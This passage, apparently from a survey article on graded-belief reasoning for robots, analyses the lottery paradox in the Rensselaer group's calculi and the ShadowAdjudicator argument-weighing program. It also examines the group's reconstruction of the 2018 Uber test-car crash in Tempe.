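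One could leave out that last step, since the list alone contradicts the statement that t₁ or t₂ or one of the others will win. The limit would then keep the list, at strength 2, apart from the statement, at strength 5, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord intended.

But the theorem about levels provides a way around the limit here, as it did for the detective. The agent can restate "the list includes every ticket" at strength 2, which lets strand 4 go through. It can then do the same with "some ticket will win". Write W for that statement:

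1. B⁵(a, now, W), by strand 3.
2. B²(a, now, ¬W), by strand 4 with the restated premise.
3. B²(a, now, W), from line 1 by the theorem.
4. B²(a, now, ψ) for any statement ψ, from lines 2 and 3 by the closure rule, because both premises have strength 2.

Lines 2 and 3 violate even the harmless half of the consistency condition, which forbids believing a statement and its negation at the same strength. They also violate asymmetry, because line 3 means that believing W is more reasonable than believing ¬W, and line 2 means the reverse.

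Dropping the theorem would not be enough to block line 4. Suppose the agent also has an unrelated belief of strength 3, for example that Alice is the murderer. W follows from W and the belief about Alice together, and their strengths, 5 and 3, are close enough to combine. By the weakest-link rule, the agent then also believes W at strength 3, and it can combine this weaker belief with beliefs of strength 2. It can weaken the premise about the list in the same way.

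A designer could block both routes by letting the closure rule use each belief only at the highest strength the agent has for it. The gap limit would then block the detective's inference about the back door and every other inference that combines a certainty with a presumption. So the limit either fails to stop the contradiction or also stops much ordinary reasoning.

Even this strict version of the limit does not handle ordinary lotteries. The agent in the example is certain of Γ_L by stipulation. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, points out that people normally learn about a lottery by being told about it or reading about it in a newspaper, which gives them a good but not conclusive reason to believe the description. Suppose that the agent finds the description evident, which is strength 4. It then also believes W at strength 4. Its beliefs about the tickets have strength 2,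 a difference of only 2, so it may combine them with the description, conclude that no ticket will win, and combine that conclusion with W. It again believes every statement at strength 2, even though it used each belief at its highest strength.

The solution also needs the belief that t₁ will lose to be weak. In S, probabilities alone cannot raise it above strength 2. But odds of a trillion to one sound more like "beyond reasonable doubt" than "some presumption in favour". At strength 3, the belief would be close enough to certainty for the agent to combine the two, and the contradiction would return. The labels that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu adopted in 2019 make the problem worse, because strength 4 is now called "overwhelmingly likely", and a ticket with those odds is surely overwhelmingly likely to lose.

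A lottery with three tickets is enough to produce a contradiction whatever the gap limit is:

1. Ticket 1 has a two-thirds chance of losing, and so does ticket 2. The agent believes at strength 2 that ticket 1 will lose, and at strength 2 that ticket 2 will lose.
2. By the closure rule, it believes at strength 2 that both will lose.
3. There is a two-thirds chance that one of them will win. By the probability clause, the agent believes at strength 2 that ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win.
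4. The beliefs in steps 2 and 3 contradict each other and have the same strength, so the agent believes every statement at strength 2.

This derivation uses no certain premises, weakens no beliefs and combines no beliefs of different strengths, so setting the limit to zero would not block it. The fault is in how S treats strength 2. A statement gets that strength if it is more likely than its negation, but the conjunction of two such statements can easily be less likely than its own negation, and the closure rule doesn't account for this.

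The weakest-link rule limits the effect of the contradiction, because one at strength 2 cannot produce a belief of strength 3. This improves on the ungraded calculus, in which one contradiction makes the agent believe everything without qualification. An agent that acted only on beliefs of strength 3 or more would be safe from this paradox, but it could not act on any belief that S derives from probabilities alone, however high those probabilities are.

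Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not appear to have published a reply or a fix, and they do not list the gap limit among the open problems for S.

### Giving up free conjunction

Kyburg answered the paradox by rejecting the principle that when two beliefs are each justified, believing their conjunction is always justified too. He jokingly called the insistence on applying this principle everywhere "conjunctivitis". On his view, a person may believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they will all lose.

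Suppose an agent accepts a statement when its probability is above 99 per cent. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the chance that none of k chosen tickets will win is 1 − k/1,000. The agent may then believe that nine particular tickets will all lose, since the chance is 99.1 per cent, but not that ten will. More generally, the chance that at least one of several statements is false is never greater than the sum of their separate chances of being false. An agent that keeps track of this sum can safely combine some of its beliefs. Teng (2012) examines when a bound on the joint chance of error allows such restricted combination. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, brings conjunction back as a "lossy" rule, under which certainty can be lost when conclusions are combined.

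Under the weakest-link rule, a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise, so combining even a trillion equally strong premises does not lower the strength. A five-step scale makes it hard to add a reduction for each combination. If every combination lowered the strength by one step, a certain belief would have no strength left after five combinations. A more sensible rule would have to count premises or track their chances of error, and the agent would then need something very like the probabilities that the verbal grades were supposed to replace.

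In *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference*, Prakken develops a middle position that suits proof-based systems better. He notes that a deduction from two or more fallible premises combines their fallibility, so its conclusion may be weaker than any of them. A deduction from one fallible premise and any number of infallible ones is exactly as fallible as that one premise. His system therefore lets agents deduce freely from a single fallible premise, but a deduction from several can be challenged by an argument for the opposite conclusion. An agent can then accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and that exactly one ticket will win, without having to accept that they will all lose.

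The gap limit in S does nearly the reverse. It stops an agent from combining a presumption with a certainty, even though this adds no risk, but lets it combine a trillion presumptions, which adds a lot of risk. Prakken also remarks that the paradox doesn't arise if acceptance comes in degrees. S has degrees, but its closure rule treats belief at each strength as full belief, so the paradox still arises within a single strength.

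Most philosophers after Kyburg were unwilling to give up conjunction and looked instead for a better principle about when to believe probable statements. Kelp agrees that the principle about probable statements is the one to reject, and argues that versions of the paradox arise without assuming conjunction or consistency. People combine beliefs all the time, and an agent that couldn't would be unable to finish most proofs. For a machine, Prakken's restriction seems more promising, since it still allows proofs that combine one doubtful observation with general rules that are certain.

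### Letting the arguments defeat one another

Pollock keeps conjunction and denies that an agent may believe that any particular ticket will lose. He treats reasoning as a network of arguments, most of which support their conclusions only if nothing defeats them. The odds give the agent an argument that ticket 1 will lose. But the agent has equally good arguments that each of the other tickets will lose, and it knows that one ticket will win. Together these imply that ticket 1 will win. The same reasoning applies to every ticket, so the other arguments defeat each one and they all fail. Pollock calls this the principle of collective defeat. The agent withholds judgment about whether each ticket will lose, but still believes that each is very unlikely to win.

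He supports this with an argument about buying lottery tickets. If a ticket costs a dollar, pays a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, its expected payout is $1,000 and you should buy it. But if you were justified in believing that it would lose, not just that it probably would, buying it would be irrational whatever the prize. This is a good argument against full belief, but it has less force against S, since someone who merely presumes that a ticket will lose might still buy it. Whether they would depends on how strengths affect decisions, which S leaves open.

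Pollock also separates deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. If the evidence for two diseases is tied, a medical program should record that the diagnosis is unknown and take that into account when it compares the expected results of its options. It should not pick one disease at random and treat it, because the wrong treatment might do more harm than no treatment.

Collective defeat creates a further problem when the agent knows about the lottery only from a newspaper. If every ticket lost, the newspaper's description would be wrong, so the arguments about the tickets together seem to defeat the description. To avoid this, Pollock considers every consistent way of marking arguments as defeated or undefeated, and lets the agent believe only conclusions that are undefeated on all of them. Each marking rejects the argument about a different ticket and keeps the other arguments and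 the description, so the agent can believe the description but can't conclude that any particular ticket will lose.

Several authors have criticised this treatment or proposed alternatives. *The Collapse of Collective Defeat* (1992) describes Pollock's rule as designed specifically to avoid the paradox. Doerpmund (1997), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, argues that Pollock's theory still fails on it, and Verheij (2014), in *Arguments and Their Strength*, shows how to handle collective defeat within standard probability theory. Prakken objects that if a high probability isn't enough for acceptance, many statements that seem clearly acceptable would no longer qualify, and this is the most troubling objection for a robot.

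### A robot with many safe assumptions

Robots face the same problem outside lotteries. In Prakken's example of a complex machine, one can reasonably accept of any given part that it will not malfunction, while knowing that some part eventually will. Poole argues in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning* that the paradox also affects programs that assume what is typical unless they learn otherwise, once those assumptions are explicit.

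Suppose the ward robot from the earlier example checks 200 beds and, for each patient, is 99.5 per cent sure that they are safely in bed. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are safe is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In S, the robot presumes of each patient that they are safe, so by the closure rule it presumes that they all are. By the probability clause, it also presumes that at least one is not, because the chance of that is 63 per cent. This is the same contradiction as in the three-ticket case, and it arises even though none of the robot's beliefs about individual patients looks reckless.

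Kyburg's approach sensibly allows the robot to report each patient as safe but not to report that everyone is. Pollock, however, treats independent judgments differently from lottery tickets. He imagines 10,000 judgments of colour, each 99.9 per cent reliable, so the chance of at least one mistake is over 99.99 per cent. If all the other lottery tickets lose, the last one must win, whereas the last colour judgment is still 99.9 per cent likely to be correct if all the others are. The judgments therefore don't defeat one another, and Pollock concludes that one may believe them all, even jointly. This protects ordinary trust in one's eyes, as he wanted, but a robot that reasoned this way would accept that all 10,000 judgments were right when the odds against it were about 22,000 to one.

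S goes further, because it gives every percept strength 5. A robot that perceived 10,000 colours would be *certain* that it had made no mistake, but if it also knew how reliable its camera was, it would presume that it had made at least one.

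## The inductive calculus, its likelihood scale and its argument-weighing program

The inductive deontic cognitive event calculus (IDCEC) adds graded beliefs to the full DCEC, so a robot is no longer certain of everything it sees. Its rules fix how strongly an agent believes what it perceives or what another agent reports. A program called ShadowAdjudicator searches for arguments in the calculus and decides between those that conflict.

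The Rensselaer group was using an early form of IDCEC by 2020. Giancola's 2023 dissertation gives the full account of the framework, under the name "cognitive likelihood". *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, published in January 2024, contains the current scale and four of the inference schemata.

### Seven requirements for a reasoner

Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues (2020), in *Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI*, listed five properties that they wanted in an automated reasoner, and wrote that they knew of no system with all five. The list has since grown to seven. In the 2024 wording, roughly, the reasoner must:

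1. withdraw conclusions when new information undermines them (logicians call such reasoning "defeasible" or "nonmonotonic");
2. resolve inconsistencies where appropriate, tolerate them where necessary, and keep reasoning either way;
3. use more values than true, false and unknown, specifically probabilities and likelihood levels;
4. support its conclusions with arguments whose individual steps are open to inspection;
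5. use only inference schemata, deductive or inductive, that a machine can check;
6. reason about what people know, believe, desire, perceive, intend and communicate;
7. attempt problems that no program can solve in general.

The fifth and seventh are the additions, and the seventh concerns provability. No program can decide, for every first-order formula, whether given premises prove it, and the group's calculi also allow statements about properties of properties, which makes the general problem harder. The requirement is therefore only to solve particular cases. In one of the group's examples, David knows that having large incisors is a scary property and that any dog with a scary property is scary. He sees that Rover has large incisors, and ShadowProver proves that Rover is scary. When a search takes too long, the program gives up.

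The group uses the fifth requirement to reject ASPIC+, a framework by Modgil and Prakken that has strict rules, which guarantee their conclusions, and defeasible rules, which only create a presumption in favour of theirs. The group argues that its own inductive schemata are as checkable as any deductive rule. This is a weak objection, since a program can check the use of a defeasible rule just as easily. IDCEC itself produces only presumptions whenever a premise has level 1 or 2.

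Bringsjord and colleagues also checked OSCAR, Pollock's program, against the list. OSCAR gives each statement a strength between 0 and 1, which is not a probability, and lets stronger arguments defeat weaker ones. Bringsjord and colleagues admired the program but objected that it has no explicit schemata for inductive steps and that its first-order language cannot represent beliefs safely. The second objection is stronger, for the reason shown in the earlier example of the detective and the owner of the knife.

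### The scale and its changing names

The 2020 scale has 13 values, from −6 to 6. Zero is "counterbalanced" (no belief either way), 1 is "more likely than not" and 2 is "likely". Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2022) named the remaining positive levels in *Novel Intensional Defeasible Reasoning for AI*. The 2024 scale has 11 values, like the 2019 scale in *Learning Ex Nihilo*.

| Level | Name in 2022 | Name in 2024 | 2024 name of the matching negative level |
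|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | certain | (none) | (none) |
| 5 | evident | certain | certainly not |
| 4 | overwhelmingly likely | evident | evidently not |
| 3 | very likely | overwhelmingly likely, or beyond reasonable doubt | overwhelmingly unlikely, or beyond reasonable belief |
| 2 | likely | likely | unlikely |
| 1 | more likely than not | more likely than not | more unlikely than not |
| 0 | counterbalanced | counterbalanced | (none) |

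Between 2022 and 2024 the group dropped "very likely", and every name above it moved down by one number. In 2021, when the scale ran to 6, a percept produced a belief at level 4, and in 2024 it still does. Level 4 was called "overwhelmingly likely" in 2022 but is now called "evident", so the same rule now assigns more confidence to what is perceived.

S defined each strength in terms of Chisholm's "more reasonable" relation. The four schemata printed in 2024 do not use that relation. A level gets its meaning from the rules that produce it and the rules that use it, which is how the group treats belief in general. This avoids several faults of S, including three clauses that could rank statements in a circle and four unspecified functions. But the rules do not determine whether a designer who enters a belief as "likely" should have entered it as "overwhelmingly likely".

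### How an agent gets its levels

The perception rule is:

from P(a, t, φ), derive B⁴(a, t, φ)

The group reserves certainty, level 5, for mathematical propositions. Perception yields only level 4 because the senses can mislead an agent about the external world. This reason does not obviously apply to inner perception, such as awareness of being in pain, where illusion is less likely. But the rule has a single perception operator, so inner and outer percepts both yield level 4.

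The new rule removes the worst feature of perception in S, where every percept was certain. But it still treats all percepts equally, so the ward robot's poorly placed floor camera and its ceiling camera both produce "evident" beliefs. A designer who trusts one camera more than the other has to add that difference by hand.

The group presents IDCEC's schemata as additions to those of DCEC, but the two sets also conflict. In DCEC, perceiving implies knowing and knowing implies truth, so an agent that perceives φ can derive φ as a fact, however doubtful its graded belief is supposed to be. A designer has to remove the step from perceiving to knowing for the doubt to have any effect.

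Reports have their own rule:

from S(b, a, t₁, φ) and t₁ < t₂, derive B¹(a, t₂, φ)

If b tells a that φ, a later believes φ at level 1 (more likely than not). This fills a gap in DCEC, where the hearer learned only what the speaker believes. The rule treats every speaker the same, whether an expert or a known liar. If a thousand people separately report a fire, the agent has a thousand reasons to believe at level 1 that there is a fire, but the rules never combine them into a reason to believe it at level 2.

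A third rule carries beliefs forward in time:

from Bˢ(a, t₁, φ) and t₁ < t₂, where Γ does not prove ¬Bˢ(a, t₂, φ), derive Bˢ(a, t₂, φ)

Γ stands for the formulas available to the reasoner. A belief keeps its level until the reasoner can prove from Γ that the agent no longer holds it at that level. This makes the calculus nonmonotonic, because adding a formula to Γ can remove a conclusion. However, none of the four printed schemata has a negated belief as its conclusion, so something else has to establish that the agent has stopped believing φ, such as a rule the designer writes or a decision by ShadowAdjudicator to reject an argument.

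The last of the four is the weakest-link rule:

from Bˢ¹(a, t, φ₁), …, Bˢᵐ(a, t, φₘ), where φ₁, …, φₘ together prove φ and do not prove a contradiction, derive Bˢ(a, t, φ), where s is the smallest of s₁, …, sₘ

The rule replaces the gap limit with a condition that the premises must not contradict each other. Without the limit, a detective who is certain that the murderer left by the back door, and finds it likely that Alice is the murderer, can conclude that Alice likely left by the back door.

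The rule accepts only levels from 0 to 5. Suppose an agent believes at level −2 (unlikely) that Alice is in Rome. Her being in Rome would prove that she is in Italy. If the rule accepted negative levels, the agent would conclude that she is unlikely to be in Italy, although she may well be in Milan. The agent should first turn its belief into a positive one, that she is *not* in Rome, at level 2. The 2021 version of the calculus has a schema for this, which pairs belief in a statement at one level with belief in its negation at the opposite level.

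That schema also replaces the consistency condition of S, which required an agent to be certain of each statement or its negation. An IDCEC agent can be at level 0 on the claim that the number of stars in the galaxy is even, and it is then also at level 0 on the claim that the number is odd.

### Contradictory beliefs

The condition on the weakest-link rule blocks the simplest route from a contradiction to an arbitrary statement. An agent that believes φ and also believes ¬φ may not use the two together as premises. But the condition covers only the premises of one step, and splitting the inference into several steps gets round it. Take the ward robot again, and assume that it believes at level 4 that nobody is on the floor and in bed at once:

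1. The robot believes at level 4 that the patient was on the floor (floor camera).
2. It believes at level 4 that she was in bed (ceiling camera).
3. From step 2 and its background belief, it believes at level 4 that she was not on the floor. These two premises are consistent.
4. From step 1 alone, it believes at level 4 that she was on the floor or there is a fire. One premise, no contradiction.
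5. From steps 3 and 4, it believes at level 4 that there is a fire. These premises are consistent too, since both are true if she was in bed and the ward is burning.

The same steps prove that there is no fire. So under the weakest-link rule as printed, the robot still believes almost anything, as it did in DCEC. The dissertation's further schemata alone cannot fix this, because adding rules does not invalidate the derivation.

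One possible repair is to record the original premises behind each belief and apply the condition to all of them. Step 5 would then fail, because it depends on both cameras and on the background belief, which are jointly inconsistent. IDCEC already requires complete arguments, so this record is available. Alternatively, ShadowAdjudicator could reject one of the conflicting beliefs before the agent reasons further, but the two cameras are tied at level 4.

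When the conflicting beliefs have different levels, anything derived from the conflict can be no stronger than the weaker belief. If a visitor tells the robot that the patient is on the floor and the ceiling camera shows her in bed, the robot can derive that there is a fire, but only at level 1. DCEC still handled reports better, because it kept the visitor's beliefs separate from the robot's.

IDCEC does better on the lottery paradox if we assume that adjudication comes first. Suppose the agent believes of each ticket, at level 3, that it will lose, and believes at level 4 that some ticket will win. By the weakest-link rule, it has a level 3 argument that no ticket will win, but its level 4 belief defeats that argument. It can also argue at level 3 that ticket 1 will win, because some ticket will win and all the others will lose. This argument ties with its belief that ticket 1 will lose.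 If a tie leaves the agent at level 0, it believes that some ticket will win and withholds judgment about each one, which is Pollock's answer.

### Ten premises, each 95 per cent probable

Suppose a robot's plan depends on ten independent premises, each 95 per cent probable, and the designer has entered each as "overwhelmingly likely" (level 3). The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, which could fairly be called "more likely than not". Under the weakest-link rule, however, the robot believes at level 3 that all ten are true. With 14 premises the chance falls to 49 per cent, so at least one premise is probably false, but the robot still believes at level 3 that they are all true.

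The rule also accepts level 0, where the result is more extreme. An agent that is counterbalanced about whether each of ten fair coins will land heads is also counterbalanced about whether all ten will, although the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. A designer who knows the odds can enter a better level directly, but the agent won't derive it from its beliefs about the separate coins.

The probability that several statements are all true can never exceed the probability of the least likely one. It reaches that maximum only if the others are all true whenever the least likely one is. The ten premises might all come from one camera and be wrong only when the camera is broken. Their joint probability is then 95 per cent, and the weakest-link rule is correct. If no two premises are ever wrong together, the joint probability falls to 50 per cent. The rule therefore always assumes the best case. Possibility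 theory, another way of measuring uncertainty, gives some support to a rule of this form, but "overwhelmingly likely" is still a poor description of a 49 per cent chance.

The error carries over into adjudication. ShadowAdjudicator compares the levels of arguments and ignores how many premises they have, so a long argument from premises at level 3 defeats a short argument from a single premise at level 2, however many chances the long one has had to go wrong. Someone who inspects the long argument can count its premises and discount it accordingly.

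### Finding and comparing arguments

The algorithm behind ShadowAdjudicator is one of the main contributions of Giancola's dissertation. In outline, the group's published examples run as follows:

1. The designer enters background beliefs with their levels, and sensors or other agents supply percepts and reports as formulas.
2. Given a question, the program looks for an argument for the statement and an argument for its negation.
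3. ShadowProver does the deductive work inside each argument, and the schemata for graded belief fix the level of the conclusion.
4. If the conclusions conflict, the one with the higher level prevails.
5. When a new percept or report arrives, the program reasons again from the enlarged set of formulas, and its answer may change.

The sample query in RAIRLab's *ShadowProver*, the code repository for ShadowAdjudicator's copy of the prover, shows what ShadowProver does. Given that John believes he is happy and believes he is smiling, the prover has to prove that John believes he is happy and smiling. This inference applies the principle about combining beliefs that Kyburg rejected.

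Giancola and colleagues demonstrated the comparison in 2022 with the Nixon Diamond, a standard puzzle in defeasible reasoning. Nixon was a Quaker, and Quakers are pacifists, but he was also a Republican, and Republicans are not pacifists. On the 13-value scale, their agent believes at level 4 that Quakers are pacifists but only at level 1 that Nixon was a Quaker, so the conclusion that he was a pacifist has level 1, meaning more likely than not. The agent believes at level 3 that Republicans are not pacifists and at level 5 that Nixon was a Republican, so the conclusion that he was not a pacifist has level 3. The agent accepts this second conclusion because its level is higher.

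They chose these levels themselves. They rated it evident that Nixon was a Republican, because he registered as one, and likely at most that he was a Quaker, because the evidence was that both his parents were. The pacifist argument still loses at level 2, so the verdict does not depend on the exact number within that range. But a reader who considers it evident that a man with two Quaker parents was a Quaker would raise the pacifist argument to level 4 and reverse the result. The program is useful here because it shows exactly which premise is in dispute.

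*Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* allows a human operator who uses a reasoner as a tool to stipulate how good the premises are, but requires a reasoner that models an intelligent agent to do this itself. IDCEC partly meets this requirement. Its rules assign levels to percepts and reports automatically, though crudely, while the designer still assigns levels to generalisations such as "Republicans are not pacifists".

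This procedure leaves two problems open. The rule that the higher level prevails does not settle ties, which will be common because every percept is at level 4 and every report at level 1. The procedure may also fail to enforce the condition that premises must not prove a contradiction. As with the group's counterfactual program, a prover that finds no contradiction before its time limit may accept inconsistent premises, and a second program that checks the argument has the same limitation. The weakest-link rule therefore fits poorly with the requirement that machines can check every schema. In the three case studies of 2024, however, the searches did not come close to the time limit.

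### Waiting at a green light

Giancola's driver waits at her green light because she finds it "highly likely" that the car on her left will run its red one. "Highly likely" is not a name on either scale, but level 3 of the 2024 version is close. With d for the waiting driver, or for a program in her place, and c for the other car, one can write the reasoning in IDCEC like this:

1. d perceives that c's light is red and that c is accelerating, so d believes both at level 4.
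2. d believes at level 3 that a car accelerating towards a red light will run it.
3. By the weakest-link rule, d believes at level 3 that c will run the light.
4. d believes at level 4 that if c runs the light and d pulls out now, they will collide.
5. So d believes at level 3 that pulling out now will lead to a collision.

The opposite argument is that drivers stop at red lights and c's light is red, so c will stop. The first premise is among the best-supported generalisations about traffic, and a designer could reasonably enter it at level 4. This argument would then defeat the other, and the car would pull out.

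A human driver avoids this mistake because she treats the acceleration as a sign that *this* driver is an exception. Comparing likelihood levels does not capture that, so the designer has to restrict the general rule to cars that are not speeding up, or give it a lower level than experience warrants.

The same difficulty arises if c brakes hard at the last second. The new percept supports an argument that c will stop, but it is still true that c was accelerating a moment ago, so the argument from that fact keeps its level 3. For the agent to change its belief, either the new argument must be stronger or the designer must specify that braking cancels the inference from the earlier acceleration. The agent must reason again after every percept to revise its beliefs, but doing so does not determine which evidence is out of date.

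People who see the car accelerate may also reason back to the intention that would explain it, because they know that drivers who mean to run a light accelerate. This is abduction, or inference to an explanation, and the group lists it among the next steps for its calculi. A naive version leads to contradictions. Suppose d knows that drivers who mean to run a light accelerate, and that drivers who do not mean to run it look up at the signal. If d saw a driver do both, d would infer both that the driver means to run the light and that he does not. In the group's first attempt at a better schema, an agent who perceives the effect and knows the general connection comes to believe the explanation. The schema assigns no level to this belief, although a guess about someone's intentions surely needs one.

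Even a correct belief about the other car is not enough to make d wait, because the schema that turns a duty into an intention uses DCEC's ungraded "believes", which none of the four printed schemata connects to a level. Waiting would also be justified without a high likelihood. It takes only a few seconds and a collision may kill someone, so d should wait even if c is *unlikely* to run the light (level −2). The levels rank the strength of d's beliefs, but they do not represent how much delay is worth accepting to avoid an unlikely death.

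### Reasons for using words instead of numbers

Giancola argues for likelihood levels on the grounds that they express qualities of uncertainty, whereas probabilities express quantities, and that a machine that has to interact well with people needs to represent how they reason. This is persuasive for one purpose, modelling what somebody else believes. A car's program that predicts whether the driver opposite will wait should describe her beliefs in terms close to her own. But the argument doesn't show that the program should represent its own beliefs about traffic in that form.

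*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* also criticizes the tradition of inductive logic that goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for assigning a probability to each statement but paying little attention to arguments. It adds that people very rarely use probabilities, and usually get them wrong when they have to. Its example is the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active woman named Linda. Many judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true.

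IDCEC handles this case fairly well. If an agent finds it unlikely that Linda is a bank teller, it believes at level 2 that she isn't one. From this it infers, also at level 2, that she isn't a feminist bank teller, so it finds both descriptions equally unlikely. These inferences never make the more detailed description look more likely, but they also don't make it look less likely, which it normally is.

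Appealing to how people reason also fits poorly with the group's stated aim. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues answered an imagined critic who suggested giving machines a folk psychology. They replied that they were formalising precise, rational thought, hopefully without the known biases of ordinary people, and would start from the thinking of accomplished mathematicians. If that is the aim, a machine has no reason to avoid calculating just because drivers do not calculate. The third requirement on the group's list also asks for probabilities as well as levels, so the case against numbers is not meant to exclude probabilities.

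The group's case for the scale does not include an experiment on how well it matches people's use of these words. It does not establish that ordinary speakers rank "evident" above "overwhelmingly likely", or that two people mean the same thing by "likely". Giancola and colleagues acknowledged the wider problem in 2022, when they called their approach adequate for AI but declined to call it adequate as an account of human thought until cognitive scientists had tested it.

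Giancola and colleagues discussed one experiment on reasoning, Ruth Byrne's Suppression Task. People learn that Mary has an essay to finish, and that if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library. Most conclude that she will study late. When they also learn that she will study late if the library stays open, most no longer draw that conclusion, although it still follows logically. Giancola and colleagues built a harder version, in which the agent is told only that Mary's mother knows that Mary's father knows about the essay. An ideal agent in their calculus that is certain of every premise still concludes that Mary will study late. They expected people to respond as Byrne's subjects did, but had not run the experiment.

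Graded belief allows a more charitable reading of Byrne's subjects. The extra sentence reminds them that the library may close, so they may become less sure that having an essay means studying late. If that premise drops from "certain" to "likely", then Mary will likely study late by the weakest-link rule, which is also what a sensible person would say.

### The software since 2023

In 2020 the group had not yet automated the rules its arguments needed, and ran simplified proofs in ShadowProver instead. By 2022 ShadowAdjudicator could generate and compare the arguments about Nixon and Mary, and its code was public and under active development. The dissertation followed in May 2023 and included applications to autonomous driving and the Monty Hall problem.

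On 11 October 2023, RAIRLab archived the copy of ShadowProver on which ShadowAdjudicator depends, making it read-only. The group may only have wanted to keep a working version unchanged, since the page carries a warning against moving it. The January 2024 paper still used ShadowAdjudicator and announced further work on abduction, arguments that contain pictures, and paradoxes of perception. No later version of IDCEC or ShadowAdjudicator appears to have come out under either name by October 2026.

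## The fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018: two arguments about braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous car. In 2020, Giancola and colleagues used the crash to argue for IDCEC, proposing that the car could have stopped in time if it had compared two arguments about braking and acted on the one with the stronger conclusion.

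The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact. The main failure was in what the software inferred from those detections, so the crash is a reasonable test for a system of reasoning.

### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the events from the car's recorded data. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. The road was dry and lit, and there was no crosswalk. Radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later.

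| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
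| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which Giancola and colleagues worked from, explains these predictions. The software predicted an object's path from its classification and past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could extrapolate pedestrians' movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

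Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's past positions. It therefore treated her as a new object, either standing still or about to move along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. Avoiding her would now have required harder braking than the software's limit of 7 m/s². For such emergencies, Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called "action suppression", in which the software checked the hazard and the human operator could take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.

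The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had not allowed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Giancola and colleagues write that the car then began braking, but it is unclear from the data whether it did. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which disengaged the system. The car had already slowed a little, but only for a right turn at the next junction, and it was travelling at 39 mph when she took over.

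### The operator and the missing safeguards

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her last glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

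The investigators also held Uber responsible for the conditions that made this likely. People are very bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and about five months before the crash Uber had started testing with one operator in each car instead of two. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors that the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

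The design lacked safeguards too. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers but had not designed the software to account for them. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands.

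Giancola and colleagues attribute the death to errors in the car's design and do not mention the operator. This omission is understandable in a short paper about machine reasoning, but it makes the car's reasoning look like a larger part of the cause than it was.

### Two reasoners and an adjudicator

Giancola and colleagues propose equipping a car with several automated reasoners and an adjudicator. Each reasoner receives sensor data and builds an argument for an action at each time step. When the reasoners disagree, the adjudicator compares their arguments and chooses.

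The Tempe example has two reasoners. The first, r₁, copies what Uber's software did. The second, r₂, keeps the woman's past positions however the software classifies her. Radar first detects her at time t₀, lidar first detects her at t₁, and t₂ is a moment later. The numbers in brackets are levels of belief on the group's 13-value scale, where 1 means "more likely than not" and 2 means "likely".

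| Time | Argument of r₁ | Argument of r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | The object is stationary (1), so there will be no collision (1). | The object is stationary (1), so there will be no collision (1). |
| t₁ | The object is stationary (1), so there will be no collision (1). | The object is not stationary (2) and does not perceive the car (2), so there will be a collision (2). |
| t₂ | The car does not need to brake (1). | The car needs to brake (2). |

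The adjudicator chooses r₂'s argument because level 2 is higher than level 1, and the car brakes.

Giancola and colleagues set these levels by hand. They explain in a footnote that r₂ has a higher level because its belief rests on several observations, while each of r₁'s beliefs rests on one. This is a sensible reason, but they give no rule for converting a number of observations into a level. The group's later perception rule does not provide one, since it assigns level 4 to every percept.

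Their reason would also sometimes support the wrong conclusion. By 3.9 seconds before impact, Uber's software had kept the same classification long enough to use some tracking history, and it predicted that the "vehicle" would continue up the left lane. A reasoner copying the software would then have based its belief that there would be no collision on more than one observation. If several observations justify level 2, the two arguments would have tied.

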